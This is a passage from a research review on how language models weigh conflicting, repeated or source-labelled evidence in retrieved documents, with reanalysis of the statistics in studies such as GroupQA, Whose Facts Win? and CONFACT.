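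Of these experiments, this one is the closest to ConflictingQA with a single document. It is somewhat reassuring that supporting and opposing evidence had effects of similar size. But the same model wrote and read the evidence, which may have made it unusually persuasive. Every trial also used the five-step prompt, with its instruction to work out an answer from general knowledge, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly the model would respond to evidence under an ordinary prompt.

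The questions also limit what the shift can mean. One asks whether the United States should continue fracking, and the paragraphs describe jobs on one side and earthquakes on the other. No fact makes Yes the true answer, so the evidence has no likelihood ratio in the ordinary sense. A shift here may show that the model gave more weight to the considerations it had just read.

### Persuasion inside the model

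Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, looked for where in a model a persuasive text changes the answer. They gave models from four open families multiple-choice questions, with either a passage arguing for a wrong option or a neutral sentence. Then they replaced the output of one internal component at a time with its output from the neutral run, to see which replacements restored the right answer.

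The only components that mattered much were a few attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. These heads copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama 3, restoring only the attention pattern of one such head raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points on average. Earlier heads pick up keywords in the persuasive passage and redirect the later ones. When persuasion worked, the main head's signal jumped from one option to another instead of weakening gradually.

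Such a jump looks unlike the gradual updating in Bayes' rule. But Sun and colleagues tested only multiple-choice prompts, where a head that copies one of four options may well produce jumps even if the model's uncertainty changes smoothly elsewhere. Kawada and Kellis found a related gap between judging evidence and using it. On logic puzzles, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when asked to solve the puzzle.

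## Many documents: number, repetition and order

A search for "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?" returns several pages on each side, and some of them may be rewrites of the same press release. A test with one page per side can't show whether a model counts four rewrites as four pieces of evidence or one. Naphade built GroupQA to study groups of documents like these. It contains 1,635 contested yes/no questions, including the one about caffeine, and 15,058 web documents, about nine per question and split almost evenly between Yes and No.

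The method closely follows ConflictingQA's. GPT-4o wrote questions in 95 categories, which again include both "Volcanology" and "Vulcanology". A template turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, and Naphade collected the top ten Google results for each. The later steps are much the same, but Naphade mentions no minimum relevance score and no check that the tested model could recognise each paragraph's stance. Some of the paragraphs are weak evidence. For example, one of the No paragraphs for a question about diamond mining is a reference-list entry that gives the title of an article about rural Liberia but contains no argument.

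Four models answered each question without documents and again with the full set, and between 10.4% and 21.5% of their answers flipped. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the majority of the documents on 69% of questions, but only 12.1% of its answers flipped. If both figures cover the same questions, it must already have agreed with the majority on at least 57% of them before reading the documents, so most of that agreement did not come from reading them.

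### Paraphrases and distinct documents

In GroupQA's best-known experiment, Naphade gave the models only documents that opposed their prior answers, adding more, up to ten, until the answer flipped. The documents were either distinct web pages or GPT-4o's paraphrases of a single page. The table shows the average number of documents needed to flip an answer, counting only the questions where the answer flipped.

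| Model | Flips, distinct | Flips, paraphrased | Gap in points (rough 95% interval) | Documents needed, distinct / paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 8.9 (0 to 18) | 1.52 / 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 "FL" (probably Flash-Lite) | 63.7% | 75.6% | 11.9 (3 to 21) | 1.44 / 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 6.9 (−2 to 16) | 1.27 / 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 6.4 (−3 to 15) | 1.34 / 1.95 |

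Naphade doesn't report the sampling error of these gaps. The intervals here come from the usual formula for two independent samples of 200 questions, the size of the subset in this experiment:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/200 + p₂(1 − p₂)/200]

By this estimate, Gemini's gap is unlikely to be chance, DeepSeek's is borderline, and the other two could easily be noise. The formula probably overstates the errors, because both conditions seem to use the same questions. If flips on the same question have a correlation of 0.5 between conditions, the errors shrink by about 30% and all four gaps just reach significance. The four models saw the same material, so their agreement is weaker support than four separate experiments would be.

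The number of documents is a bigger worry. A GroupQA question has on average fewer than five documents on each side, but GPT-4o can paraphrase one page any number of times. Naphade doesn't explain what happened when a question ran out of distinct documents. If the distinct condition stopped at four or five documents and the paraphrases continued to ten, the paraphrases had more chances to flip the answer.

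The averages in the last column fit this suspicion. Suppose the paraphrases produced all the flips that the distinct documents did, just as quickly, plus some extra ones. To raise the averages to the reported values, the extra flips would have to come after five to eight documents, depending on the model, which is about where distinct documents would run out on many questions. Because these late flips raise the average for paraphrases, they would also partly explain why distinct documents appear to work faster.

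Some of that speed may be real. Naphade reports that distinct documents flipped more of Llama's answers than paraphrases did when the model was given only one or two documents. With one document, though, there is no repetition, so any difference must come from the choice of page or from the paraphrasing. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, found that four models' accuracy was two to six percentage points lower with one paraphrased document than with the original.

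Naphade compares the result to the illusory truth effect, the tendency of people to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. There is little research on whether language models share this tendency. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) identifies only one earlier direct test, which Griffin and colleagues ran in 2023 on a model that is no longer available. The comparison is also loose, because people in such experiments usually rely on a sense of familiarity, while the models in GroupQA had every paraphrase in their context and could have detected the repetition.

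### Equal numbers of copies and pages

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, later used 138 of ConflictingQA's questions to compare copied pages with different ones while keeping the number of documents the same. They began with one page for the side they wanted to strengthen and two for the other side, then added either three exact copies of the single page or three different pages that supported the same answer. Both additions gave the favoured side four documents against two. The table shows how much more often the model chose that side, in percentage points, averaged over both sides and two document orders.

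| Model | Four copies of one page | Four different pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9 | 40.8 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1 | 42.2 | 8.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9.2 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.1 | 53.4 | 16.3 |

Different pages had more influence than copies in three of the models, and the two were about equal in Phi-4-mini. This is the opposite of GroupQA's ranking, so it is doubtful that repetition generally sways models more than independent support does. But copies still had 69% to 96% of the effect of different pages although they added no information, so GroupQA's warning that repetition can sway models is well supported.

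Liu and colleagues showed the models only the first 200 and last 193 characters of each page, so there was little argument to read. Models may rely more on the number of documents when given such short excerpts than when given full paragraphs. The study also tested exact copies, which are easier to recognise than paraphrases.

Models can be more or less likely to accept a claim when the documents supporting it are paraphrases rather than exact copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested several models on false claims about invented people, with three news reports supporting each claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims when the reports were identical and 100% when the wording differed. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% with identical reports and only 34% with different wording. A filter that removes exact copies would therefore do little to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro against paraphrases.

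Even splitting a single page into several records can increase its influence. Liu and colleagues presented 160 words from one page either as one record or as four records of 40 words, with the words in the same order. On the ConflictingQA questions, splitting raised the probability of the page's answer by 10 to 25 percentage points. Much of this came from the extra headers and labels around each record. When both versions had the same layout and length, the increase fell to 1 to 10 points but remained positive in all four models. A search system that passes on several paragraphs from one long article may therefore give that article more weight than a short one with equally good evidence.

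Repetition has much less effect when the documents don't disagree. Ross and colleagues asked 1,900 questions about fictional events, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% correctly from one document, 72.1% from five copies of it and 71.6% from five paraphrases. With five documents from different genres, such as a news story and an encyclopedia entry, it answered 87.8% correctly. The gain remained on a smaller set of questions for which no document contained the answer's exact wording.

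These results are compatible with repetition having a strong effect when documents conflict. To answer a question about a fictional event, the model has to find and understand a fact. If it has misread a passage, another copy does not help, but a differently written account might. When documents support opposite answers, the model also has to decide how much weight to give each side, and the number of copies affects that decision.

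### How much repetition should count

Documents with a common origin often fall between exact copies and independent evidence. For reports with normally distributed errors of equal size, k reports whose errors have correlation ρ are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent reports. Nine reports with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 1.8 independent ones. Counting all nine would greatly exaggerate the evidence, while counting them as one would throw some of it away.

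Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether current models get this balance right. Each problem had a hidden yes/no answer and three reports from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being correct. They varied how strongly errors were correlated within each source, and told the model the exact figures. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth as much as 3 independent reports if their errors were independent, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 if the reports always matched.

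Some systems instruct a model to count each source only once, and Shao and colleagues measured the effect of this instruction. When the reports had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 problems, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. That is almost exactly the error built into the rule itself, so their answers must have been nearly perfect without it. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when errors were independent, but it did better when the reports were pure repeats, which suggests that it had been giving repeats too much weight.

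The strongest of these models could combine independent reports almost perfectly when the prompt gave them the numbers, but web pages rarely explain how their errors are related. Liu and colleagues prove that if the same visible texts could have come from one origin or from several, no method that reads only those texts can always tell which. A wrong guess can cause large errors even in ordinary statistical methods. In a simulation for *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), 16 reports had a single origin. Ranges calculated by assuming independence contained the true value only 40% of the time, compared with 86% for ranges that took the origin into account.

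*Whose Facts Win?* reports that repetition can override a model's preference for credible sources. Telling a model that documents share an origin reduces the influence of repetition in only some models. On the ConflictingQA questions, Liu and colleagues labelled the copies and added a rule to count them once, which reduced the copies' influence by about 10 points in Mistral-7B but didn't clearly help the other three models. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to a note that all the reports reprinted one story, while two smaller models didn't significantly change their verdicts. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), an explicit weighting rule raised Qwen3.6-27B's response to shared origins by 53 points but Qwen3.5-9B's by only 0.3. Removing duplicates before the model reads them is more dependable, if the software can identify them.

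### Starting from a disagreement

Naphade also ran the flipping experiment from a balanced start, with one Yes document and one No document in the prompt. The models then changed their answers much less often and needed more added documents to do so. For Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents kept more of their influence than paraphrases did. In some tests on smaller models, paraphrases still had more influence.

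Naphade suggests that conflict makes models discount redundant evidence, and recommends that search systems deliberately retrieve dissenting pages. A less favorable explanation for the greater stability is that models respond to the share of documents on each side. A single document opposing the model's prior would then have a large effect because it is all the evidence, while adding it to a balanced pair would bring the opposing share to only two thirds. By Bayes' rule, two equally strong and independent documents on opposite sides cancel out, so the next document should move the odds as much as it would have without them.

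Greater stability also isn't always good. A balanced pair makes a model less likely to change its initial answer when it sees new evidence, whether that answer is right or wrong. GroupQA has no answer key, so it can't show whether the pair preserves right answers more often than wrong ones.

### Order

With one supporting and one opposing document, Llama 3.1 70B kept its prior answer 3.5 percentage points more often when the supporting document came first. Naphade reports the same tendency in all the models but doesn't give the number of questions in this test. If it used 200 questions, the difference would be seven answers, which could easily be chance, but if it used all 1,635, the difference would be about 57 answers and much harder to dismiss.

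Averaging over document orders can hide much larger effects in each order. Liu and colleagues wrote four independent reports about fictional products and compared presenting them as four separate records with merging them into one record. For Qwen3-8B, separate records raised the probability of the favoured answer by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order. The average effect was a drop of about 4 points, which by itself would suggest that the arrangement of the reports hardly mattered.

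Models do not always favour the first document. In the early experiments with two conflicting paragraphs, some models favoured the second. In *Lost at the End* (2026), models answering questions about images did 16.5 points better when the useful document came first rather than last. But *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models generally did better on conflicts between text and numerical data when the most recent source came later in the prompt. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), reversing the order of two conflicting documents flipped 11.4% to 25.2% of answers to health questions.

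A preference for early documents may come partly from how language models process text. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained different kinds of network to recall lists. A network that processed the list from left to right recalled the beginning especially well, while T5, whose encoder can use the whole list at once, did not. Most chatbots also process their input from left to right.

Giving extra weight to the first document may also be sensible, because search results normally arrive with the best match first. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), the prompt described the documents as ranked, and all the models relied more on the first ones when they were in ranked order. When the order was shuffled, the models could still find the important documents. GroupQA's prompt numbers its documents but doesn't mention a ranking, so its order effect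 is harder to justify this way.

### Reasoning and explanations

Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of Yes by less than half a percentage point, and concluded that models mostly use it to justify answers they have already reached. But the prompt asked the model to reason only after giving an initial answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model works through the documents first.

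The measure is also weak because it averages changes in both directions. A model that moved from No to Yes on 100 questions and from Yes to No on another 100 could show no effect. But Naphade describes the answers before and after reasoning, plotted in the appendix, as highly correlated. This suggests that cancelling doesn't fully explain the result, and that reasoning after the answer probably did change little.

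In another test on 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would have the most impact if removed, then removed each document in turn and recorded which removal changed the probability of Yes most. Llama had named the right document in 26% of cases. With about nine documents per question, random guessing would be right roughly 11% of the time, so Llama did better than chance but was still usually wrong.

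Removing one document at a time is also an imperfect standard. If two pages make the same decisive argument, removing either one changes nothing because the other remains, and the test may identify a minor page as the most influential. Documents could also tie exactly. Naphade defines beliefs by the probabilities of the words Yes and No, but the appendix also includes a prompt for the model to write out its probabilities. If the experiment used these written figures, removing any one of several documents could leave the model's answer at exactly 0.7. The 26% is a good reason not to rely on a model's account of which page swayed it, though it probably understates how accurate such accounts are.

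### Whether larger models are harder to move

Naphade concludes that larger models resist evidence more. The claim rests on a measure called plasticity, the average size of the shift in the probability of Yes, regardless of direction:

plasticity = average of |p₁ − p₀|

The reported plasticity is 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, about ten times as high. These values appear to be the difference between the average posterior and the average prior rather than plasticity.

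| Model | Average prior | Average posterior | Difference | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.551 | 0.629 | 0.078 | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 "FL" | 0.640 | 0.641 | 0.001 | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.681 | 0.688 | 0.007 | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.607 | 0.671 | 0.064 | 10.4% |

Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the difference between the averages, but not in plasticity, which is defined as the average size of the shifts. Gemini's average, for example, barely moves, although it flips more answers than any other model. Plasticity therefore can't be smaller than the difference between the averages, but DeepSeek's reported plasticity is 0.075 and its difference is 0.078. Unless the two figures come from different sets of questions, 0.075 can't be the average size of the shifts.

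Another figure in the paper helps to estimate Llama's real plasticity. Naphade gives the rise in its average probability as 0.074 ± 0.084, with 95% confidence. This must contain a misplaced decimal point, since the averages differ by only 0.007 and an error of 0.084 over 1,635 questions would require shifts larger than probabilities allow. With 0.0074 ± 0.0084, the standard deviation of the shifts is

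0.0084 × √1,635 / 1.96 ≈ 0.17

For shifts with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the average size would then be about 0.14, nearly twenty times the reported plasticity. That is much closer to the curve that Naphade fitted to ten Llama and Qwen models on 100 questions:

plasticity = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^(−0.097)

The curve gives a plasticity of 0.18 for a model with one billion parameters, 0.15 for eight billion and 0.12 for 70 billion. By this estimate, an eight-billion-parameter model moves about 1.2 times as far as one with 70 billion, and doubling a model's size reduces its plasticity by about 6.5%. The curve accounts for less than half of the variation among the ten models, and some of the decline may reflect more confident priors in the larger ones.

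A modest downward trend remains within two model families, but it doesn't extend to the test in which every document opposed the model's prior. In that test, distinct documents flipped 62.9% of Llama 70B's answers and 67.6% of DeepSeek 8B's, a difference well within sampling error, and the Llama answers that flipped took fewer documents to do so.

Other experiments give little support to a general rule about model size. On the ConflictingQA questions, Liu and colleagues found that four copies of a page shifted the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 by 43 points and the smaller Phi-4-mini by 9, while the effect on Qwen3 was slightly smaller at 14 billion parameters than at 4 billion. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* reports no steady relationship with size. Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models and found that models of the same size could respond differently to evidence.

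## Whether models take account of the source

ConflictingQA can't show whether a model would answer differently if it knew who wrote the two texts, because Wan and colleagues remove each page's web address. An experimenter could test this by adding a source label to each text and running the trial again with the texts unchanged, so that any change in the answer comes from the labels. Swapping the labels is a stricter test because each text then appears under both names.

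Whether a model should change its answer because of a source label depends on what other evidence the documents in the experiment provide. If a cancer research agency and an unsigned post each state a conclusion about aspartame without giving reasons, a reader has little besides the agency's reputation to judge by. If the post describes a large trial that anyone can look up, its author's name matters much less.

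### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert designed the conflicts in *Whose Facts Win?* so that only the source could favour one side. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities. The two tables in a pair differ in one detail, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, and both versions are equally plausible.

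The sources are fictional too. A government source might be the civil registry of an invented town, and a newspaper might be the town's *Herald*. Social media users have names like @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals have common American names. A model therefore can't use what it has learned about the BBC or a particular ministry, but it can still use what it has learned about newspapers and governments in general.

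The model chooses between the two values, A and B. Its source preference is the change in the probability of A when the labels are added:

SP = P(A | both tables, with labels) − P(A | both tables, without labels)

If a model gives A a probability of 56% without source labels and 68% when A is attributed to a registry and B to a social media user, its preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. The unlabelled baseline includes both tables, so subtracting it cancels any leaning towards one value or option letter. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over all the pairs, in both orders.

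All 13 open models, from four families, preferred a fact with a named source to one marked as having no source available. The combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models ranked governments and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

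When the models could also answer "Can't be answered", the ranking was the same for 11 of the 13. Without labels, that answer is clearly the best one, since nothing in the tables favours either value, but seven models gave it a probability below 5%.

### Two copies or two sources

Repetition could reverse these preferences. Schuster and colleagues showed models a government table and a conflicting table from social media users. They varied the number of users separately from the number of copies of the users' table. GroupQA's paraphrase experiment did not separate these two factors.

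| Support for the social media value | Average change in preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Two copies, from two users | 33.9 |
| One copy, credited to two users | 6.2 |
| Two copies, from the same user | 30.0 |

Repeating a claim had about five times the effect of adding a second user. The second user should matter more, since two people who agree may have checked the fact separately. When the social media value appeared twice, all the models favoured it over the government's, even if both copies came from one user. A prompt telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

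Training worked better in the one model they tried, Gemma 3 4B. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy to give the same answers as the original had given without repetition:

loss = 0.2 × D(original without repetition, trained without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, trained with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities. The first term preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary pairs, and the second penalises any change caused by a repeated table. The sources in training were only newspapers and private individuals, while the test used governments and social media users. Training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by 79% when a government conflicted with an unnamed source, and by 78% when it conflicted with a social media user.

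The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for a government over an unnamed source. Its preference for a government over social media users rose from 3.4 points to 9.1, so the procedure didn't simply preserve the old ranking. The procedure also can't test whether that ranking was good, because it uses the original model's answers as the standard.

### Naming the better source and relying on it

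Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources they rated as more credible. They compared the replies with the models' choices on 15 contrasts between sources for each of 13 models, or 195 cases in total. The stated preference was in the same direction as the choices but significantly stronger in 139 cases, and in the opposite direction in 38. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people in their choices but older people when asked.

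The models were more alike in what they stated than in what they chose, perhaps because a direct question brings out the conventional view. Even so, their statements matched their choices much better than one-to-five credibility ratings matched win rates in the study by Wan and colleagues.

For *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu replaced general reputation with an explicit track record. They wrote 500 scenarios and tested 13 models. In one scenario, two observers disagree about where a reference binder is, one reporting the upper cabinet and the other the lower. Later checks had confirmed 7 of the first observer's 8 earlier reports, but only 4 of the second observer's 8. A second version exchanges the two track records and leaves everything else alone. The model chooses a cabinet in each version, and the effect of the swap is

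P(lower | the "lower" observer has 7 of 8) − P(lower | the "upper" observer has 7 of 8)

The models are also asked, in a fresh conversation, which observer has the better record. The table gives results for five of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, with effects in percentage points.

| Model | Names the better observer | Track-record swap | Separate observations, eight versions | Separate observations, two messengers |
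|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the better observer, but the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol changed its answer every time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 fell in between, although they recognised the better record about equally well. Asking the models only which source was more reliable would have shown no difference among the five.

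Probability theory gives a rough idea of how large the effect should be. By the formula for coin tosses, an observer with 7 correct reports out of 8 has an 80% chance of being right next time, and one with 4 out of 8 has a 50% chance. If their errors are independent and nothing else favours either cabinet, the odds for the first observer's answer are

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5) = 4

That is a probability of 80%, so a model that always picks the more probable cabinet should follow the better record in both versions, as GPT-6 Sol did.

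But each scenario also includes a trusted record of where the binder was at 10:00, which may favour one of the cabinets. The later observations show only part of the binder's label, so a reader who thinks that binders rarely move could reasonably stick with the earlier record in both versions. Zhang and colleagues therefore score neither answer as correct. This reasoning only partly justifies Qwen3.8-27B's answers. In another test, its choices moved 44 points when a report described a time after the trusted record instead of before it.

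The model also understood the track records less precisely than the 99.5% figure suggests. When both observers had 7 correct reports out of 8, Qwen3.8-27B recognised the tie in only 0.3% of cases, and GPT-5.4 in 4.3%. Qwen3.8-27B could state both observers' exact scores 36% of the time. But adding those scores to the end of the prompt left its swap effect at zero, so a failure to extract the numbers can't be the whole explanation.

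The last two columns of the table measure how far models' choices move when reports trace back to separate observations instead of a shared one. The first averages over eight versions of each scenario, which also vary the track records and the clarity of the evidence. The second compares two messengers who pass on the same observation with two who pass on different ones. GPT-5.4 responded strongly in both tests, although it made little use of track records. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by 0.7 points in one test and 42.3 in the other, so a single score would be misleading.

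### Making a known fact count

The gap between recognising a better source and relying on it can shrink without new evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen models with text added just before the final question in all 500 scenarios. One addition restated the relevant facts in prose, another arranged the same facts as a structured record, and a third combined that record with a general rule for weighing evidence. The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events occurred.

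| Model | Original | Irrelevant text | Facts restated | Structured record | Record and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

The figures give the effect, in points, of swapping track records. Irrelevant text of similar length didn't raise them, so the larger models were responding to the restated facts themselves. The further rise with the rule is less surprising and less interesting, since the rule tells the model to consider past reliability, while the restatement contains no instruction.

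Nothing made the 9-billion-parameter model use track records, but it did respond to the rule in the test with two messengers. Adding the rule to the structured record there raised its response to separate observations from 36 points to 58. Its response to the rule was only 0.3 points on the core scenarios, which test the use of track records rather than shared origins.

Telling a model to check its sources can make it rely less on good sources as well as bad ones. Pradhan and Goley found that models rely on a source with impossible statistics even when they can detect the flaw. They also gave models a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. They scored reliance from 0, where the model's estimate matches the average of the other sources, to 1, where it matches the source in question. With the checklist, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28, but its reliance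 on valid ones also fell, from 0.68 to 0.50. Qwen 32B's reliance on both increased.

Pradhan and Goley call the overall result blanket scepticism, which seems too harsh for GPT-5.4. Its reliance fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones. But the checklist required knowing the flaw in advance, and a chatbot reading unfamiliar web pages would not know it.

### An answer without a reason

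In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) measured the effect of naming a source without supplying a document. They added a sentence such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X was wrong, to difficult multiple-choice questions. They tested four models in English and four Indian languages, and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without the sentence. The models switched to the wrong answer 41.1% of the time when the sentence attributed it to an expert, and 12.5% of the time when the sentence attributed it to most people who had seen the question.

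The expert had more influence than the majority on every model. Gemma 4 31B followed the expert's wrong answer in 66% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-32B each in 37%, and GPT-5.4 in 17%. The experiment used only one sentence for each kind of source, so some of the difference between the expert and the majority could come from the wording.

A switch rate of 41.1% sounds alarming, but the model had no way to know that the expert was wrong. The paper's control conditions make it possible to estimate when deference pays. Accuracy was 84.9% when the expert's answer was right, 30.0% when it was wrong, and 49.9% with an irrelevant sentence instead. If an expert is right with probability p, then

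accuracy with the expert's answer = 84.9p + 30.0(1 − p)

This exceeds 49.9% whenever p is above about 0.36. The calculation assumes that a real expert's mistakes resemble the randomly chosen wrong options and don't cluster on the questions that the models find hardest. Even if this isn't quite true, deferring to a genuine subject expert would probably have improved these models' results, but deferring is risky because someone who isn't an expert can write the same sentence.

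A fairer test of whether models defer sensibly is whether they defer more to more reliable sources. Ravikiran and Vohra also described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows how often each model gave up its correct answer for the source's wrong one.

| Model | Right 20% of the time | Right 50% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
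| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma distinguishes best between reliable and unreliable sources here, although it seems easily swayed in the comparison of experts and majorities. Qwen followed a source that is usually wrong as often as one that is usually right, which is hard to justify however much a model trusts sources in general. It is harder to judge whether GPT-5.4 resisted too much. It answered only 46% of the questions correctly by itself, so a source that is right 90% of the time should usually be worth following. But the table covers only questions it had answered correctly, and it may have been more confident about those, which the experiment didn't measure. The smallest rates may also include some switching by chance, which can't be ruled out because the paper doesn't report how often the irrelevant sentence led a model to the same wrong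 option.

Simply endorsing an answer can sway models more than giving evidence for it. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one of two sentences to 8,627 medical questions. One made a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option, and the other only endorsed that option. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated evidence and 49% after the endorsement. The figures were 43% and 62% for gpt-oss-120b, and 63% and 73% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

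One likely reason is that a model can check a clinical claim against its medical knowledge but has nothing to check in a bare endorsement. The endorsement also names the option outright, whereas the model has to work out which option the evidence supports. Wan and colleagues similarly raised a paragraph's win rate by adding a sentence that made its answer obvious but added no argument.

The attribution also mattered. An endorsement made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 points more often when it came from an authority, 53 points more often with a neutral attribution and 4 points more often when it came from a patient. Each question had only one kind of attribution, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the questions. The result for the neutral attribution suggests that much of the effect doesn't depend on authority. A model can reasonably discount a patient's choice of diagnosis,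 but it shouldn't discount the patient's account of their own symptoms in the same way.

### Real pages of unequal credibility

In a web search, the source label comes with an article, and the article itself may show which side to believe. Ge, Wu and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), built CONFACT from claims that professional fact-checkers had judged. They turned 3,180 claims into yes/no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611, and human annotators confirmed a conflict for 287.

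One claim is that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that he had, while the BBC reported that Pogba called the story "total fake" and would take legal action. The BBC has a better reputation, but its article also contains better evidence, Pogba's own denial, so a model could answer correctly without knowing anything about either outlet.

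Ge and colleagues gave three open models the five most relevant paragraphs, with or without a description of each outlet's record from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Accuracy is a poor measure here because the correct answer is No for 82% of the 287 claims, so a model that always answered No would score 82%. The table instead gives the paper's other measure, macro-F1, which averages performance on the Yes and No questions. On this measure, a model that always answered No would score only about 45 out of 100.

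| Model | No source information | Descriptions beside the paragraphs | Credibility used in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2 | 67.8 | 68.1 | 61.7 |
| Mistral | 67.9 | 69.8 | 64.1 |

The descriptions helped a little. The paper's text reports a ten-point gain in F1 for Llama 3.1 on the larger set of 611 claims, but the matching rows of its results table show gains of about three points at most. Using credibility to choose which paragraphs the model reads made the results worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a reputable outlet may have published nothing relevant to a claim, so promoting it can displace the page that settles the question. Search systems should therefore be careful about ranking pages by reputation instead of relevance.

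People also found it hard to judge reputation. The annotators rated nearly 96% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, and often trusted outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check considers unreliable. When four researchers judged 20 of the claims, they were right about half the time whether or not they saw the descriptions, but that sample is too small to detect a modest benefit.

CONFACT adds information about an outlet's record, so it doesn't show the effect of a familiar name alone. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested this with real search results for products, hotels and academic papers. They identified the websites each of 12 models favoured among results that met the same requirements. They then took one item each from a favoured and a disfavoured site and swapped the sites' names and addresses, leaving the descriptions unchanged.

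The same item did better under the favoured name for every model in every subject area, though not always significantly. The advantage ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points for products and from 9 to 21 for academic papers. In the original search results, an item from a favoured site sometimes met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured site. When the model chose only one of the two, it chose the worse item 68% of the time in the median case. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) likewise reports that preferences for real sources can completely override content, and that simple prompts often fail to prevent this.

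Song and colleagues suggest that models learn to judge quality by a site's name. They trained three small models on pairs of products with invented shop names, one of which appeared on the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, when both products were equally good, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time. Models can also use a shop's name to guess missing information. When descriptions left out a price that the user cared about, models sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop is usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products lowered the favoured shop's share of choices by 28 percentage points for Tulu 3 8B, but by only 3 for Qwen3.5-27B, which still chose it more than 90% of the time.

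It is reasonable for a model to use a source's reputation when information is missing, but not to rely on it almost as much once that information is supplied, unless the source's name also carries information about something else, such as delivery or returns. The invented tables in *Whose Facts Win?* contain no argument and no way to check either value, so the results show which kinds of source models favour when they have nothing else to go on. They can't show how much a label would count against a well-argued page, or whether a model would recognise that a particular source lacks expertise on the question.

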